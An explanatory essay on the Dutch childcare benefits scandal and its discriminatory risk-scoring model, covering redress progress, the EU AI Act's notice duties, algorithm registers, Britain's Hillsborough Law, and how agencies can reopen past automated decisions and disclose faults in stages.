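Fraud teams investigating a suspect childcare agency treated the parents who used it as suspects too. Parents could also come under suspicion through the tax authority's risk-scoring model, which had learned from past cases which applications were likely to contain errors. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model did not show them why an application had scored high.

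The model influenced whom officials checked, but how much a parent then owed depended on the officials and on how they and the courts read the law. In an invented example, a parent has childcare costs of €10,000, receives €9,000 in benefits, and can prove that she paid the childcare agency €9,700. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep 97% of the benefit and repay €270. The tax authority would have demanded the whole €9,000, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. If officials also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she could not get the usual payment plan.

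The rules for redress reflect this division. In a March letter to parliament, the junior minister in charge of redress wrote that a parent counts as a victim if officials handled her case with bias, applied the law too harshly, or wrongly labelled her as having acted with intent or gross negligence (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). A July letter gives five signs of bias, including stopping the benefit without assessing the individual case and refusing it over the slightest irregularity (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). All five concern how officials treated a parent, regardless of why they opened her file. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents into this procedure, but officials would have treated those who made small mistakes just as harshly. The model itself also caused harm by sending people without Dutch citizenship into the procedure more often.

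### Blacked-out files

Parents who asked why they owed money often could not find out. When some finally obtained their files in 2019, many pages were blacked out. The parents could not see what the authority suspected or whether it had received the documents they had sent, so they had nothing specific to contest.

The case became public through people outside the tax authority. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents who had used one suspect childcare agency, and the National Ombudsman criticised their treatment in 2017. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept investigating. A parliamentary inquiry reported unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Sandra Palmen, who is now the junior minister in charge of redress, was a lawyer at the tax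 authority in 2017. She wrote in a memo that year that the authority had acted wrongly in the González Pérez case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

Parents still have trouble getting their files. Welingelichte Kringen's *Ombudsman wil dat toeslagenouders beter geïnformeerd worden* describes a father who asked for his personal file in 2021 and never received it, despite several promises. The redress organisation stopped supplying personal files in December 2024 without telling him, three months before the government announced the change. The organisation still supplies a different, case-related file, and about 900 parents were waiting for theirs in March 2026.

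### How redress has gone

About 69,000 people applied for redress by the end of 2023, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to the Dutch government web page *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). Each victim gets back what the authority wrongly collected and receives at least €30,000. By February 2026, all of them had received the result of their main assessment, though about 7,400 were contesting it.

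For many parents, this did not cover everything they had lost because of the debt, such as a home or a job. Over 20,000 had claimed compensation for additional damage by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 claims in total. Only about 3,300 parents had received this compensation by March. That month, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reported that some 9,000 parents were in a queue that would have taken another 15 years to clear.

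The government is therefore moving the people in that queue to two quicker routes, which pay fixed amounts for each kind of loss. One is an online service, MijnHerstel. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the progress report for the first half of the year, describes it as speeding up, but only about 75 parents had signed a settlement through it by early July. Most parents prefer the other route, a foundation called SGH. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reported in September that SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and would need to complete 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027.

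Courts have not been able to speed this up. In June 2026, the highest administrative court found that decisions on additional damage had completely stalled and that fines for delay no longer helped. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*, a lower court still imposes them because parents would otherwise have no way to enforce a judgment. The court allows the authority 66 weeks on top of the statutory 52, then fines it €50 a day, up to €15,000.

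Official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, put the cost of the whole operation at about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. A copy of official answers on berthub.eu gives just over €1.7 billion for the main compensation payments. Much of the rest presumably went to cancelled debts, extra damages, administration and support from municipalities. Money cannot repair some of the harm, and the government is still working on measures for children whom the authorities took away from affected parents. A letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) discusses these measures.

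### Notice, explanation and public registers

The AI Act will give people in the EU some of what these parents lacked. Article 26 requires an agency to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. If a decision significantly affects someone, Article 86 lets her ask the agency to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's part in it. These duties will affect benefits decisions only from December 2027. Neither article requires the agency to write to people again if it later discovers a fault. European data-protection law does require such letters after a serious leak of personal data, so lawmakers could use that rule as a model.

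An explanation helps only if it contains something a person can check. "Your income was too high" would accurately report the result from the benefits agency's program, but it would give the claimant nothing to check. A letter stating that the agency counted $2,800 for April, from two employer returns of $1,400 each, would let the claimant spot the mistake quickly. Even if nobody can say exactly why a learned model produced a high score, the agency can always list the data the model used.

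Journalists, lawyers and researchers can use public registers of government algorithms to find out which systems exist and what to ask about. If a register had listed citizenship among the Dutch model's inputs, someone would probably have questioned that choice sooner.

Registers have been far from complete, however. The Netherlands Court of Audit found only 5% of government AI systems, about 22, in the Dutch register. In Britain, where central departments have to publish records of such tools, parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, but nobody knew how many there should have been. Agencies also decide for themselves what counts as AI, as the Dutch probation service did with OXREC, so a register should cover any software that shapes decisions about people. Lawmakers could make registration a condition of using the software, since an agency now loses nothing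 if it forgets an entry.

### The British duty of candour

Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require officials to volunteer the truth to certain investigations. People call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 football supporters died and police blamed the crowd for mistakes the police had made. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (WTOP News, 2026) reported that the House of Commons passed the bill unanimously in July 2026, after the government agreed to include the intelligence services, with a secure procedure for sensitive information.

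The Lords were then expected to approve it within weeks, but UK Parliament's page *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, last updated on 26 November 2026, still lists it as a bill. The current text is a House of Lords version dated 21 October.

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the version that left the Commons. Authorities and officials would have to tell an inquiry if they thought they had relevant information, and then provide whatever it asked for, even if it made them look bad. Failing to comply could be a crime. The duty could also apply to private suppliers. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* quotes the ministry's example of a company whose defective software harms the public in an event like the Horizon scandal.

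Authorities would owe this duty to public inquiries and coroners, and ministers could extend it to other kinds of investigation. Inquiries usually begin years after the harm. The duty would not oblige a benefits agency to tell 1,000 claimants that it had underpaid them. It also would not apply in ordinary trials, where sub-postmasters had needed Fujitsu's fault records.

Two other parts of the bill would apply earlier. They would require each authority to have a code of ethics that includes candour, and make it an offence to mislead the public. The offence requires intent or recklessness, as well as conduct that the person knew, or ought to have known, was seriously improper. An official who insisted that a program was sound despite many fault reports on file might commit the offence, but one who wrote a vague notice about "payment issues" probably wouldn't. To help people affected by a systematic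 fault, parliament would have to add a duty to notify them individually, with a deadline.

### Reopening past decisions

A corrected program gives the right answer in new cases, but past errors remain unless somebody runs the old cases again. By then, a stopped payment may have led to rent arrears, and other agencies may have copied a false income figure into their own files.

The benefits agency could find its 1,000 cases without asking anyone to apply. It would keep a copy of the faulty version, list every decision that version made between March and July, and run the corrected program on the original inputs. Where the result changed, staff would check a sample by hand and then pay. They would also withdraw any debts and penalties based on the false income, and inform every agency that had received the false figure. If the agency waited for claims instead and 40% of the 1,000 came forward,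 600 would remain unpaid.

This method needs the original inputs. If they are missing, or if the decision depended on an official's judgement, somebody has to look at the case again and ask the person for evidence. If the system uses a learned model, retraining it may also change results in cases that the fault didn't affect. The agency can set those cases aside for human review. Some corrections will show that a claimant was paid too much. Claimants generally could not have known this, so it is usually fairest to correct future payments and leave past ones alone.

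The Dutch experience shows how hard redress becomes when nobody trusts the records. From 2020, the redress organisation assumed that the tax authority's records of old letters were incomplete. If a parent said she had never received a request for documents and staff found no copy, they accepted her account. In the summer of 2024, the organisation learned that the benefits office was still using a database of requests, reminders and replies. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation.

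The junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën) called that report incorrect and incomplete. The database records that a standard letter went out, but it doesn't reliably show whether the parent answered, and a parent whose benefit stopped for lack of a reply may have been a victim on other grounds too. The minister refuses to repeat the assessments, because doing so would be impractical and would greatly distress parents, and has promised that parents may keep their money. These are reasonable grounds for not reopening 43,000 cases, but they don't justify leaving the size of the error unknown as well. Reviewers could estimate it by reassessing a few hundred randomly chosen parents who agreed to take part, with a guarantee that nobody would lose anything, although volunteers might differ from the rest.

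### When to speak

An operator that suspects a fault has some good reasons, including security, to wait before telling the public. When a flaw lets outsiders open files on a government portal, a detailed notice would help other intruders, so the operator should withhold the method of access until it has fixed the flaw. It can still tell people that someone may have seen their files.

Privacy mostly affects how the agency gives notice. A public notice that mentions "four claimants in one village" may identify them, and a letter to a shared address can reveal a benefit claim to a violent partner. The agency can publish rounded numbers for larger areas and contact people in the way they have chosen.

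False alarms also do harm, since people who rely on a benefit will worry about any letter that mentions it. But if the analyst's suspicion on 9 July is right and takes three weeks to check, the program will stop about 140 more payments in that time. The agency can avoid most of both harms by suspending automatic stops while it checks, without having to notify 50,000 claimants.

Fear of legal liability is the reason for withholding a fault that operators are least likely to state openly. An early admission can encourage lawsuits, and the first account of a cause often turns out to be wrong. The law can reduce the risk. In England and Wales, for instance, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. An operator can also describe what happened without conceding fault. Keeping quiet to avoid claims works only as long as the people harmed do not find out, unlike keeping quiet while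 checking the facts.

Most of these conflicts ease if the operator discloses in stages. Within days, it stops the harm and warns anyone who needs to act at once, even if it does not know the cause. After a few weeks, it publishes when the fault occurred, what the system did and a range for the number of cases, and starts writing to the people affected. It publishes the full notice once it has tested the fix, and leaves until last any technical details that could help an attacker. Each statement should mark what is still uncertain and give the date of the next one. The regulator should hold the operator to those dates, because otherwise the operator could easily promise more information in its first notice and never publish it.
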